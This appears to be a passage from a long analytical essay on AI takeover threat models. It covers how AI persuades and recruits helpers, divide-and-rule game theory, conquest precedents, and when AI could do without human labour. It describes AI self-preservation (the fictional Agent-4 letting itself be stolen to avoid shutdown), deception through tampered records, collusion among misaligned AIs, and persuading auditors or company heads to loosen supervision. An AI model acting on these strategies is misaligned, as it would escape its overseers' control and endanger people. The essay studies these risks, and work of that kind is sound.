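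The models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Packing a conversation with facts helped change opinions but gave no advantage in getting people to sign. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but it increased signing mainly among those who did. An AI looking for helpers might therefore do best with people who already agree with it, and how many there are would depend on what it wanted. Millions of people would like less animal suffering, but far fewer would already agree with an AI that openly wanted to rule the world.

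AI is also good at raising small sums. In the last of the experiments with professional persuaders, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and an AI increased it by about 21 pence. Four and a half months later, when the researchers gave people another chance to donate, neither the canvassers' nor the AI's earlier persuasion had a detectable effect.

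In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found that an AI that succeeds at influencing people in one area won't necessarily succeed in another. They studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, and others read cards that favoured one side.

| Subject | More willing to take a first step than card readers? | More willing to put up their own bonus money? |
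|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes, to sign a petition | No clear difference |
| Investment | No clear difference, when offered financial advice | Yes |
| Health supplements | No clear difference, when offered health advice | No clear difference |

Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries. In the policy conversations, telling the model to use manipulative tactics raised the share of its replies that contained them from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not make it significantly more successful. An AI that had learned to recruit people in Britain might find that the same approach fails in India.

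A conversation can sometimes affect behaviour for months. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a field experiment that gave patients a chatbot to use around a medical visit. The chatbot's effect on the diagnostic tests they had persisted three to six months later, long after their access had ended, though some may have kept asking other AI tools for advice. Concern for their own health gave these patients a reason to keep using what they learned, which someone working for an AI's benefit might lack.

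### Growing attached

Loyalty may depend more on a relationship than on arguments. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and personal and others cold and formal.

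The warm versions were more engaging at first, by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but the lead shrank to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Over the month, people still grew sadder about parting from the AI, especially if they had a warm version. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that this would happen to one extra person for every 11 who discussed their feelings with a warm AI instead of politics with a cold one. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and the warmest put some people off.

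At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Their odds of saying goodbye were about twice those of a separate group who had talked to an AI only once. This is one of the few measures of attachment that required people to give something up, but they gave up only a few moments, so we can't infer that they would have risked their jobs for the AI.

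The warm versions also made people slightly more likely to believe that AIs are conscious. The petition experiments suggest that AI is better at mobilising people who already sympathise with it. If so, a month of friendly conversation might create some of the sympathisers a power-seeking AI would need.

### The campaign to save GPT-4o

The users who demanded GPT-4o back offer evidence from outside the laboratory. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts that 381 accounts published in the nine days from 6 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5. About 27% of the posts expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Posts that complained about losing the choice of model were more likely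 to mention users' rights, so the protest reflected some anger at OpenAI as well as affection for the AI.

OpenAI gave paying users access to the model again within days. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them had asked for more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's style. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, so the protest had kept it there for about six more months. By then, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure understates its popularity, since most users don't pay and so couldn't choose it.

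Some of GPT-4o's supporters were still campaigning in October, according to the Chinese technology site 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). One of them had just proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that the company would no longer have to run it. Of the posts that *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts by theme, about 11% concerned collective action and 10% concerned users' rights and AI governance. The persuasion experiments didn't find this kind of persistence, though it comes from the few people who cared most.

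*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions could lead them to oppose its withdrawal. This happened without the model planning it or trying to recruit anyone. But the people who campaigned to keep the model were asking a company to go on selling them something they enjoyed, so their own interests favoured its survival. An AI that asked them to break into a data centre would be making a very different request.

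People can also love an AI and do nothing to save it. On 15 July 2026, when new rules on humanlike AI came into force, at least two Chinese platforms removed the companions users had created. 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026) describes Cheng Yu, who ran a hotpot restaurant in Shandong and talked to her AI boyfriend after closing. She sympathised with the angry users but thought nobody could fight the platforms. On the last evening she told him to wait for her to come home, but the message failed to send. She never told anyone about the relationship. Other users filed complaints or sued, and some tried to rebuild their companions on their own computers. A month later, the platforms still hadn't replied publicly.

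*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a research review, reports that active users of the companion app Replika expected to mourn their AI more than any other technology they were asked about, and that only a pet ranked higher. They also reported feeling closer to the AI than to a close friend. Many people would take a real risk for a close friend, but nobody seems to have tested whether these users would take one for an AI, and such an experiment would be hard to run ethically.

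### What a plan needs from its helpers

A small average effect can have large consequences when it doesn't matter which people respond. If an AI talked to two million voters and changed one vote in a hundred, it would change 20,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. But two million people would first have to listen. Participants in the experiments were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through such long conversations without payment. They also point out that an AI may be unable to reach people whose messaging services verify who is writing.

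A plan that depends on particular people is much more fragile. Suppose an AI has persuaded ten people to keep a secret base running and needs all of them for a year. If each has a 99% chance of staying loyal through any given month, regardless of what the others do, the chance that all ten stay loyal for the whole year is about 30%.

The AI could recruit more helpers than it needs. Suppose it has ten and needs only one, and each has a 90% chance of staying loyal through a month. The chance that at least one lasts the year is about 96%. But by then about seven will have left, and some may talk. If one in five of those who leave goes to the police, the chance that nobody has reported the base is about 21%. These numbers are invented, and a real group might stay together because its members liked each other or fall apart after one quarrel. Still, spare helpers protect an AI against desertion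 while making it more likely that someone exposes the plan. Exposure matters less if the work is legal and public, as the GPT-4o campaign was.

An AI could also pay the people it persuades, and someone who had doubts might stay for the money. The AI would then need an income.

### Persuading a few powerful people

An AI might not need many helpers if it could persuade the right ones. The forum essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that the heads of AI companies would be obvious targets and unusually easy to persuade. They rose to their positions partly because they expect AI to turn out well, and people tend to think highly of what they helped create. An AI that convinced one of them it was trustworthy might get more computing power or less supervision without persuading anyone else.

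We can't tell from the experiments how likely this is, because they tested paid volunteers talking to strangers about policies that few of them could affect. A company head has colleagues who disagree and more to lose from being wrong. But a company head may also talk to the company's own AI every day, and few of the limits on reach would apply.

Persuasion also wouldn't have to last long if the decision were hard to reverse. An official who approved a data centre might regret it within days but be unable to withdraw the approval. Hackenburg and colleagues mention auditors of AI systems, whom a misaligned AI could try to persuade that it was safe. If an auditor's doubts came back after the company had released the model, the AI would already have got what it needed. Requiring several people to sign over a few weeks would make brief persuasion less useful, but the later signatories would also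 need to hear from someone other than the AI.

### Factions without a mastermind

Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who expects superintelligence to build a robot economy within months, describes a danger that involves no power-seeking AI. People already use technology such as advertising analysis and news feeds to spread their beliefs, and AI will give them better tools. He thinks many groups would also use these tools on their own members, to make them more faithful to their existing beliefs. The groups with the most money and data would build the best tools, so there might be fewer ideologies, each stronger and harder to leave.

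Kokotajlo gives an extreme example in which a group, as a joke, uses a persuasion tool to make its own members want paperclips, and it works too well. The members keep using the tool so they won't change their minds, and set out to conquer everyone else. People do all the planning and fighting, but the world ends up serving a goal no sane person would have chosen. Kokotajlo calls this version very unrealistic. He expects persuasion tools and defences against them to improve gradually, but thinks even small improvements in the tools could make it harder for societies to notice a problem and deal with it together.

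One commenter replied that devotion to paperclips would lose any competition for followers, because most people find ordinary human values much more attractive. The beliefs that spread best would then be close to ones people already hold. This answers the paperclip example well, but fanaticism remains a concern because fairly ordinary beliefs have also led people to it.

The petition experiments fit Kokotajlo's account better than they fit the story of an AI that recruits strangers. AI was most effective at getting people to act when they already agreed, and members of a faction already agree with the faction. They would also hear from its chatbots so often that it would hardly matter if the effect of persuasion faded between conversations.

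Forethought notes that the need for willing accomplices has limited such efforts in the past. The more someone distorts the truth to keep a society misinformed, the more people oppose them and the fewer agree to help. AI could weaken this limit by doing the accomplices' work, so that a propaganda ministry, for example, would no longer depend on staff who might become unwilling.

### Talking people out of false beliefs

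The same abilities can help people see what is true. Earlier experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that conversations with an AI could lead people to give up conspiracy theories, and one team followed its participants for two months. An AI that makes many claims quickly can help someone whose false belief rests on dozens of supposed facts, because it can answer each of them, while a friend or relative would probably run out of knowledge or patience. Conversations with an AI can also lead people to adopt conspiracy theories.

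It seems harder to teach people to judge for themselves. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) followed 2,142 people in the United States, India and Singapore who judged whether claims were true, some with the help of a fact-checking chatbot. A week later, without the chatbot, its users had become worse at telling true claims from false ones, relative to people who had received no help. They may have relied on the chatbot's answers without learning to judge claims themselves.

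This could leave people dependent on whichever AI they ask. Forethought hopes that AI will make it easy to trace a claim to its source and see how often its author has been right. It also expects good and bad reasoning habits to reinforce themselves, since people who reason well are better at choosing tools that help them reason. If a faction supplied its own chatbot, its members would have little reason to ask another one whether the faction was wrong.

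## Does dividing people make cooperation with an AI unavoidable?

Factions that each trust only their own chatbot would find it hard to join together in refusing an AI. Each might accept terms it disliked because it expected the others to accept them. An AI could benefit from this without deceiving or threatening anyone, as long as refusing alone would leave a faction worse off than accepting.

### A game with three groups

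Suppose three countries must each decide whether to let an AI run on their servers in return for its help. We'll use invented scores for how well off each country's people are. If all three refuse, each country scores 30. Once any country accepts, the AI is strong enough to hurt the ones that refused, and each of those scores 10. A country that accepts scores 35 if it is the only one, because the AI gives it an advantage over its neighbours, but only 22 if two accept and 18 if all three do. The last column of the table shows what happens if accepting also lowers a country's score by 6, for example because others put tariffs on its exports.

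| What the other two do | Refuse | Accept | Accept and pay 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 30 | 35 | 29 |
| One accepts | 10 | 22 | 16 |
| Both accept | 10 | 18 | 12 |

Without the tariffs, accepting is better in every row. All three countries therefore accept and get 18 each, although they would have got 30 each if they had all refused. More trust wouldn't help, because even a country that was certain its neighbours would refuse would gain 5 by accepting.

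With the tariffs, if all three countries are refusing, one that accepts alone gets 29, so none has a reason to change. But if all three have accepted, one that backs out alone falls from 12 to 10, so none has a reason to back out. Both outcomes are stable, and which one the countries reach depends on what each expects the others to do. The restaurant's cooks, who would all do better by walking out together, have the same problem.

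A country may need a lot of trust in its neighbours before it refuses. Refusing is better by 1 if both neighbours refuse, but worse by 6 if one of them accepts and by 2 if both do. If a country thinks its neighbours will decide independently, it should refuse only if it is more than 92% sure that each will refuse. An AI that wanted all three countries to accept could make each a little more doubtful about the others, without convincing any of them that accepting was good for them. If the neighbours had a pact that made them likely to act alike, being 67% sure that both would refuse would be enough.

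The AI could also pay one country slightly more than 1 to accept first. The other two would then do better by accepting too, without any extra payment. Refusing would be the better choice whatever the others did only if the tariffs cost more than 12.

In *Divide and Conquer*, Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2009) classify such tactics using two standard games, which correspond to the two versions of this example. With the tariffs, the countries are playing a stag hunt, in which cooperating is best if everyone does it but risky if somebody might not. Without the tariffs, they are playing a prisoner's dilemma, and they can keep cooperating if they expect to meet again indefinitely. Suppose the countries face the same choice every year, and each refuses as long as everyone has refused so far. A country that accepts gets 35 once and 18 a year after that, instead of 30 every year. Refusing is better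 if the country's discount factor is at least 0.29, meaning that it values a payoff next year at least 29% as much as the same payoff this year.

Dividing people therefore doesn't make acceptance unavoidable if they can punish acceptance heavily enough or will face the choice again. The danger is greatest when one acceptance is irreversible. If the first country to accept made the AI too powerful for later refusals to matter, the game would have only one round.

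### When the AI can buy from anyone

The countries that accept in this example still get something from the AI in return, while Mohseni's competing suppliers get only their disagreement point.

Suppose two countries can each supply all the electricity an AI needs. Each had a payoff of 30 before the AI existed and will get 10 if it makes no deal, because the AI competes with it for land and materials. Each names the payoff it wants, and the AI buys from whichever asks for less. If one asks for 25, the other can ask for 24 and get that instead of 10. The same reasoning rules out every figure above 10. Neither country would sell for less than 10, since it can get that much without selling. Both therefore end up with 10, down from 30, whichever one makes the sale.

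This argument doesn't depend on how much the AI needs electricity. The AI might be willing to pay a thousand, but it never has to. Mohseni also considers groups with different disagreement points, meaning what each would get without a deal. If three groups' disagreement points are 5, 10 and 12, the first can get at most 10, because the second would undercut it at any higher price.

The result depends on the strong assumption that any one group can supply everything the AI needs. If the AI needed all the electricity both countries could produce, it couldn't do without either one, so each could hold out for more. Many real inputs are scarce in this way, since building a power station or a chip factory takes years. Suppliers can also avoid the result by forming a coalition and selling jointly. But each member could then gain by secretly selling a little extra, as members of the oil cartel OPEC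 have often done by exceeding their quotas.

A chokepoint may help only the people who control it. Mohseni computes an example in which 5% of the population controls the computing an AI depends on. Even if the AI doesn't care about people at all, this elite stays better off than it was before AI until the AI can produce more than 92% of its full output alone. Everyone else needs the AI to care about people a great deal, even when it can produce only half its output alone. The gap arises because the example assumes that everyone else has less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict. If they had the elite's advantages, they wouldn't need the AI to care about people in the half-output case either. Still, the example shows why a government's control over chips might not protect its citizens unless they also have some control over the government.

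### Infighting under a common threat

People who face a common threat often know they would do better together, but some still refuse to join forces. Park and Tegmark try to explain this with a model of two movements. One wants to stop AI from replacing human workers, and the other, which includes AI companies, wants to use AI without restrictions. The opponents in their model are therefore people, but the mathematics doesn't require them to be.

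Each movement divides its strength equally among its parts, and the parts fight a series of battles. A battle might be a lawsuit, a strike or a vote. If the workers' movement has *m* parts, its opponent has *n* parts, and the opponent is *s* times as strong in total, the odds against the workers in each battle are *r* = *sm*/*n*. The workers win the whole conflict once they have won *n* more battles than they have lost, and lose it once they have lost *m* more than they have won. As long as *r* isn't 1, their chance of winning is

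(1 − *r*^*m*)/(1 − *r*^(*m* + *n*))

The table applies this formula to an opponent four times as strong as the workers.

| Parts in the workers' movement | Chance against ten separate opponents | Chance against one united opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% |
| 2 | 39% | 12% |
| 3 | 8% | 8% |

Complete unity is always the best choice against a strong enough opponent, but not always against a weak one. If ten separate opponents were only as strong in total as the workers, a united movement would win 90% of the time and one split in two would win 96%. Splitting makes each part weaker, but it lets the workers lose one more battle before they are beaten.

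Park and Tegmark then ask whether groups would unite when each must give up something now and any of them can veto the merger. Against the ten stronger opponents, merging two parts raises the chance of winning by about 21 percentage points, so a group that values victory at 100 should be willing to give up as much as 21 to merge. It may refuse if it cares little about the future, underestimates what losing would do to it, or expects to gain from the other side's victory.

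Misjudging the opponent's strength can also keep groups apart. A group that thinks the opponent is forty times as strong sees almost no chance of winning even with allies, so it has no reason to unite with others. A group that thinks the opponent is no stronger than the workers has no reason to unite either. This suggests that too mild a warning about AI may leave people complacent, while too strong a warning may convince them that resistance is pointless.

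As evidence, Park and Tegmark point to digital artists in 2022, some of whom decided to wait because they thought AI art was overhyped. Within a year, the models had improved enough to take away many artists' income. Hollywood writers acted earlier, going on strike for 146 days in 2023 and winning protections against AI. Park and Tegmark also describe Keep America Beautiful, an anti-litter charity that the packaging industry created. Its campaigns split environmentalists into those who wanted to pick up litter and those who wanted companies to produce less of it.

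Most of Park and Tegmark's evidence comes from wars. In 1941, for example, 36,000 British troops defeated 150,000 Italians in North Africa, partly because the Italian positions were too far apart to help each other. These are good illustrations, but Park and Tegmark chose them to fit the model and didn't count the wars that a divided side won. In their own example of the First Balkan War, four separate states defeated a single empire that had scattered its armies, which shows that formal unity isn't what matters.

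### How a ruler can prevent a challenge

Park and Tegmark's groups fail to unite because of what they believe and what they would lose by uniting. In *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2003) model a ruler who can interfere when groups try to unite. They wanted to explain why rulers such as Mobutu Sese Seko, who ran the Congo for 32 years, could rob almost everyone and stay in power with hardly any supporters. In the 1970s, between 15% and 20% of the state's operating budget went directly to Mobutu.

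Their model has a ruler and two groups of producers, who can remove him only if both agree. When one group proposes removing him, the ruler makes the second group a counteroffer before it can answer, paid for with everything he has and whatever he can take from the first group.

Suppose that farmers and miners each get 20 under the ruler and would each get 50 without him. If the farmers propose a revolt, the ruler can offer the miners 31 to stay loyal. They would then have 51, so they take the money, and he punishes the farmers with higher taxes. The farmers expect this, so they never propose a revolt. The ruler keeps his 31, and both groups go on getting 20. He needs only savings of more than 30 and the chance to make his offer before the miners respond to the farmers. An outsider might wrongly conclude that he had some support, or that the farmers and miners disliked each other too much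 to cooperate.

This explains why foreign aid and mineral wealth can help such rulers, since both give them money for bribes that they may never have to pay. It also suggests that the ruler couldn't divide the groups if he had to tax everyone at the same rate, or if the miners could answer before hearing from him. Groups with more to gain from his removal are also harder to buy off. Acemoglu and colleagues think this may be why politicians did less damage in Botswana and Mauritius, which had powerful cattle owners and sugar planters respectively.

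An AI might be very good at making counteroffers. If both groups used it to write their messages, it could learn of the farmers' plan before the miners did and have an offer ready. But it would need the money, and the miners would have to believe it would pay them. They would also have to ignore the risk that it might later punish them. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the strategy works better when the groups are shortsighted.

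Keeping supporters through fear can cost a ruler less than bribing them. *The Control of Politicians in Divided Societies* (Padro i Miquel, 2006) models a country where people identify strongly with their ethnic group and nobody knows who would succeed the ruler. Supporters put up with a ruler who robs them because the next one might come from another group and treat them even worse. People might tolerate an AI they distrusted for the same reason, if they thought switching it off would leave them at the mercy of a rival country with its own AI.

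### Cortés and the Tlaxcalans

The Spanish conquest of Mexico is probably the best-known case of a small force defeating an empire by recruiting its enemies. Daniel Kokotajlo uses it as a precedent for AI takeover in his essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later, he made his final attack on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous allies, who made up about 99% of his army.

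Kokotajlo argues in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that an AI could take over without being stronger than the rest of the world combined. He describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process" of convincing people to obey. A conqueror can start small, and each victory brings in allies for the next one. On this view, an AI could take over with somewhat better weapons and judgement about people.

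Cortés's most important allies came from Tlaxcala, an independent state inside the Aztec Empire. Indigenous Mexico's *Indigenous Tlaxcala* describes two centuries of conflict between the Tlaxcalans and the Mexica, the people who ruled from Tenochtitlan. Cortés exploited a division that already existed. Bueno Bravo (2015) questions the story that a "handful of men" brought down the empire, and asks how far Indigenous groups supported Cortés from the beginning. According to the Benson Latin American Collection's *Invasion of Mexico*, the Spaniards gave these communities a pretext to challenge the empire, and the communities together decided its fate. The Tlaxcalans could reasonably have thought they were using Cortés.

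This makes Tlaxcala a poor match for the three-country game. If everyone had refused to help Cortés, the Tlaxcalans would have remained surrounded by a stronger enemy, rather than getting the equivalent of 30. An AI might likewise find its first allies among people who are already losing, such as the government of a country under sanctions or a rebel army with no other source of weapons. They would have little reason to join a collective refusal unless someone offered them a better alternative.

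It is less clear what the Tlaxcalans gained. Kokotajlo says the Spaniards later betrayed their allies and broke the treaties they had signed. According to the Benson Latin American Collection, the Tlaxcalans sent the Spanish Crown a painted record of their military help and asked not to pay tribute. *Tlaxcala Under Spanish Rule* dates another such painting to about 1552, when the city's government was still lobbying for privileges. The Tlaxcalans presumably wouldn't have had to keep asking if the Spaniards had rewarded them as they expected.

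But the Tlaxcalans did get something. Mexico News Daily's *Tlaxcala's role in the Conquest led to ongoing cultural repercussions* mentions that they could keep their own names, though it also mentions their reputation in modern Mexico as traitors. Tlaxcalans who later agreed to settle hostile land in the north bargained for noble status and freedom from tribute for all their descendants, according to the online encyclopedia Cliffipedia. The Spaniards had failed to conquer that land, so the Tlaxcalans still had something to bargain with more than half a century after Tenochtitlan fell.

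The conquest would be a less useful precedent if other factors explained it. Smallpox killed many people during the war, and some of Kokotajlo's readers argue that disease mattered far more than strategy. He replies that smallpox arrived after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage, that it killed Cortés's allies too, and that disease played no part in Portugal's conquest of ports around the Indian Ocean. The Spaniards also had steel, horses and guns, although many gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

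Kokotajlo thinks the missing factor was cunning, which the Spaniards had gained from earlier conquests. This is plausible, but the effect of their cunning is hard to separate from the Tlaxcalans' own reasons for fighting. A less cunning commander might also have found allies among people who had hated the Mexica for generations.

### The East India Company's Indian soldiers

The British East India Company relied on local helpers for much longer. In 1757, its commander Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey with about 3,000 soldiers, roughly two-thirds of them Indian. The ruler had around 50,000, but one of his generals, Mir Jafar, had made a secret deal with Clive and held his troops back. The Company put Mir Jafar on the throne in return for enormous payments. Three years later, when Mir Jafar couldn't keep up with its demands, the Company replaced him with his son-in-law,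 who offered more.

Mir Jafar's fall resembles Mohseni's result about competing suppliers. The Company needed a cooperative ruler in Bengal, but several men could fill the position. On the day of the battle, nobody else could have held back his troops, but afterwards he was much easier to replace.

The Company offered ordinary soldiers regular wages and a pension, which many Indian rulers didn't. By 1857, it had at least five Indian soldiers for every British one, so it could hardly have survived if they had all refused to serve.

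In that year, most of the army in Bengal did refuse. Soldiers had heard that the cartridges for their new rifles, which they had to bite open, were greased with cow and pig fat. This offended both Hindus and Muslims. They had other grievances, including changes to their terms of service and the Company's annexation of Awadh, where many of them came from. Weingast thinks people need a violation that everyone can recognise in order to resist together, and the cartridges gave the soldiers one. Many of them also came from the same villages and castes, so they knew and trusted each other.

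The Company had two other armies, based in Madras and Bombay, and these mostly stayed loyal. It also recruited Sikhs and other soldiers from the Punjab, which it had conquered only eight years earlier with the help of regiments from Bengal. Many Sikhs resented those regiments for the conquest and had no wish to help them now. The Company could use this resentment, and some Sikhs helped the British recapture Delhi.

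Division was only one reason the revolt failed. The rebels also had no agreed leader or plan, most Indian princes stayed out of it, and Britain could send more troops. An AI with spare chips could also send reinforcements by running more copies of itself, but without robots the copies couldn't recapture a city.

The revolt did end the Company's rule. The British government took over in 1858 and reorganised the army to make it harder for soldiers to act together. It increased the share of British troops, kept most of the artillery in their hands, and recruited more heavily from the groups that had helped it. British rule then lasted another 89 years. So a refusal by part of the workforce can destroy the organisation it works for and still leave the workers with a similar master that is better prepared for another refusal.

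### Would the AIs be divided too?

People might be able to use the same tactics against AIs. If several AIs wanted human help, they would have to outbid each other for it. Mohseni finds that this raises people's share, but only up to the value of what they add. If an AI could produce 60% as much alone as with human help, competition could give people up to 40% of the joint output. At 40%, the AI that won their help would be no better off than one working alone. This best case assumes that people can bargain as a single partner and that the AIs don't agree on a lower offer, which copies of one model could do more easily.

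If Carlsmith is right that copies of one model are more likely to share goals than different models, the number of separately trained AIs matters more than the number of copies. A company running a million copies of one model might have a million workers with the same goals, while a rival's model might have different ones.

Rivalry among AIs wouldn't necessarily protect humans. The conquistadors spent much of their time fighting each other. Cortés had invaded without permission, and midway through the conquest he had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. He then added the survivors to his army. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler managed to play the Spaniards off against each other, as the Spaniards had done with the locals. He guesses that the Spaniards were united in the ways that mattered, and he expects that AIs could also conquer the world while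 competing fiercely. His warning is fair, but the conquistadors came from one country and shared a religion and a language, and separately trained AIs might have less in common.

AIs with different goals could still make deals. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, describes how this might happen. An American company's misaligned AI, Agent-4, expects its developers to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. The leading Chinese AI is supposed to study the copy but joins forces with it. Each would like to cooperate for now and betray the other later, so they mix hundreds of thousands of their copies throughout the Chinese company to keep either from seizing power alone.

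After the American government shuts Agent-4 down, it spreads copies of itself across the internet and offers its help to the leaders of several dozen countries. It admits that they have reason not to trust it fully, but says that they should trust the United States even less. It also says that countries that refuse will fall behind those that accept, which puts them in much the same position as the three countries in the game. The United States responds by changing the payoffs: it threatens trade restrictions against any country that runs Agent-4, and shares 15% of its AI computing power among countries that let inspectors check their data centres. Many countries accept the American offer, but more than a dozen begin using Agent-4.

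The two misaligned AIs still put their chance of taking over at only 10%, so they approach Elara-3, an American AI that is on people's side. The three agree to divide outer space. The misaligned AIs get three-quarters of it, and Elara-3 looks after the rest for the United States and its allies. To enforce the agreement, they design another AI that all three can trust. The governments that took Agent-4 in do considerably worse than the Tlaxcalans. They never hear about this part of the deal, and some later lose power as a result.

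A story can't show that AIs would behave like this, and Kokotajlo finds the events a bit too fast and too optimistic. But the story does illustrate a problem that any alliance of AIs would face, which is that their promises are worth little unless something stops them from cheating. Mixing their copies together works only while each still needs the other, and an AI that enforces agreements is hard to build in secret. The AI Futures Project also gives the AI on people's side two advantages: it can answer truthfully when investigators ask about its goals, and people will give it more computing power if they believe it. But its rivals can lie, break laws and cause harm without asking anyone's permission.

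### Why wouldn't an AI side with people?

A misaligned AI could betray its fellow plotters to people in return for a reward. People would be better partners in some ways, because they have courts that can enforce a contract, while an AI that is plotting to break the law has already shown the other plotters that it is willing to deceive. Revolutionaries often turn on each other after they win, partly because they have destroyed the institutions that could have settled their disputes. The reward might not have to be large if the AI's goals were easy to satisfy. It might settle for some computing power and a promise that nobody would delete it, which a company could provide without asking the rest of humanity.

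An AI that always wanted more would be harder for people to win over. If the other plotters offered it a tenth of everything and it believed they could deliver, people probably wouldn't match that. It might also doubt that people would keep their promises. A company can't give an AI lasting legal rights, and a later government could take back any rights an earlier one had granted. AIs might be able to arrange to keep some power over one another after a takeover, which could be more reassuring than a contract with people who were about to lose control of the courts.

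People would also have to work out which AI was telling the truth. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 and Elara-3 spend a week testing each other, and human scientists find the results ambiguous because Agent-4 has tampered with its records and cast suspicion on its accuser. An informer would be more useful if it could point to evidence people could check themselves, such as a hidden copy of an AI on a rented server. Plotters could avoid leaving such evidence, but they would have fewer plans to choose from.

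The chance of betrayal depends heavily on how similar the AIs are. Suppose ten AIs are plotting together and each has a 10% chance of informing on the rest. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them informs is about 35%. If they are copies that all reach the same decision, that chance is 90%.

If the AIs really were different, people could use the argument about suppliers against them. People would need evidence from only one of the ten plotters, so no single AI would be a chokepoint. Each would have a reason to accept a modest reward before another AI took it, even if all ten would have done better by keeping quiet. This would work only if people could talk to the AIs separately and check what they said. The argument also gives people a reason to buy AIs from rival developers, and to follow Mohseni's advice that the AIs watching for misbehaviour should come from outside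 the group they watch.

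## How long will AI need human work?

Rival AIs would bid for human help only while they had a use for it. At present they couldn't last long without it. A refinery has to shut down if it loses 30% of its staff, and about 90% of the staff at a water treatment plant are critical to keeping it running, according to *Models for managing the impact of an epidemic* (2015). Power stations are harder to judge, because hardly anyone has tried to run one without modern suppliers. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) mentions American military bases that lost grid power and in some cases needed more than a week to start their backup generators, even with people on site.

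Data centres also need maintenance. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) tracked 1,168 GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, at the University of Illinois for about two and a half years. The average machine was down for seven minutes a day. One memory fault lasted 17 days because nobody was monitoring the chip closely enough to reset it. An AI could do much of this work itself, since restarting a machine usually takes only a typed command, but a broken chip has to be physically replaced.

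### Would killing everyone be suicide for an AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has written that losing to a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replies that an AI that killed everyone at once would probably destroy itself too. People run the grid that supplies its electricity. Its chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever built. Each step depends on a few companies, and much of the knowledge exists only in the minds of engineers who learned it on the job.

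The figure for chips is probably too low. Zeoli (2026) reports in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that cloud companies retired several older models after seven to nine years, although they still worked. On the Illinois system, engineers replaced only six chips, or 0.36% a year for one model and 0.82% for a newer one. At the higher rate, about 92% would still work after ten years, though old chips probably fail more often than new ones. Titan, an older supercomputer, did somewhat worse. Goedecke notes in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that over 95% of the chips in its best-cooled section survived for three years. After six years, the share ranged from just over 60% to more than 90%, depending on how high in the stack the chips sat.

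Some critics of AI spending who give chips a lifetime of three years mostly mean how long a chip stays profitable. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) describes one investment firm's view that data-centre hardware can become worthless that quickly because it goes out of date. An AI that couldn't get newer chips would have no reason to throw the old ones away.

So the chips might outlast the AI Impacts estimate, but they would all stop when the electricity did. An AI could prepare for that by getting people to build it a site with solar panels, batteries and a store of spare parts. Such a site might keep some copies running for years, but they couldn't multiply for long without new chips. As dnhkng points out in *The Silicon Leash*, the most advanced chips require machines made by only one company, ASML, which uses parts from more than 5,000 suppliers. A factory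 that uses those machines costs $20 billion to $40 billion and takes three to five years to build.

An AI Impacts post considers several objections. An AI might work out how to do everything itself, but it would be risking its future unless it tested those skills first, and people would probably notice it running its own chip factory much sooner than they would notice it lying about its goals. It might instead persuade or enslave the people who already have the skills, but there are a great many of them, in many countries. One commenter complained that the post misses obvious partial solutions because it never tries to solve these problems as an AI that wanted to survive would.

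Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could use the robots and laboratories people have already built to make better robot factories or develop its own biotechnology, until it no longer needed anyone. They make this argument in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, another page of their online supplement.

An AI following this plan would still have to keep people alive in the meantime. AI Impacts therefore gives good reason to doubt that an AI with long-term goals would kill everyone tomorrow, but little reason to doubt that it would do so later. An AI could also wrongly conclude that it was ready to do without human work, and both it and humanity would lose as a result.

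### Cotra's milestone

Self-sufficient AI, as Ajeya Cotra defines it, would no longer need human work, so it would lose that reason to keep people alive. She therefore treats it in Planned Obsolescence as a milestone for the risk that AIs kill everyone. She also finds it more concrete than "artificial general intelligence", which people define so differently that some think it has already been achieved.

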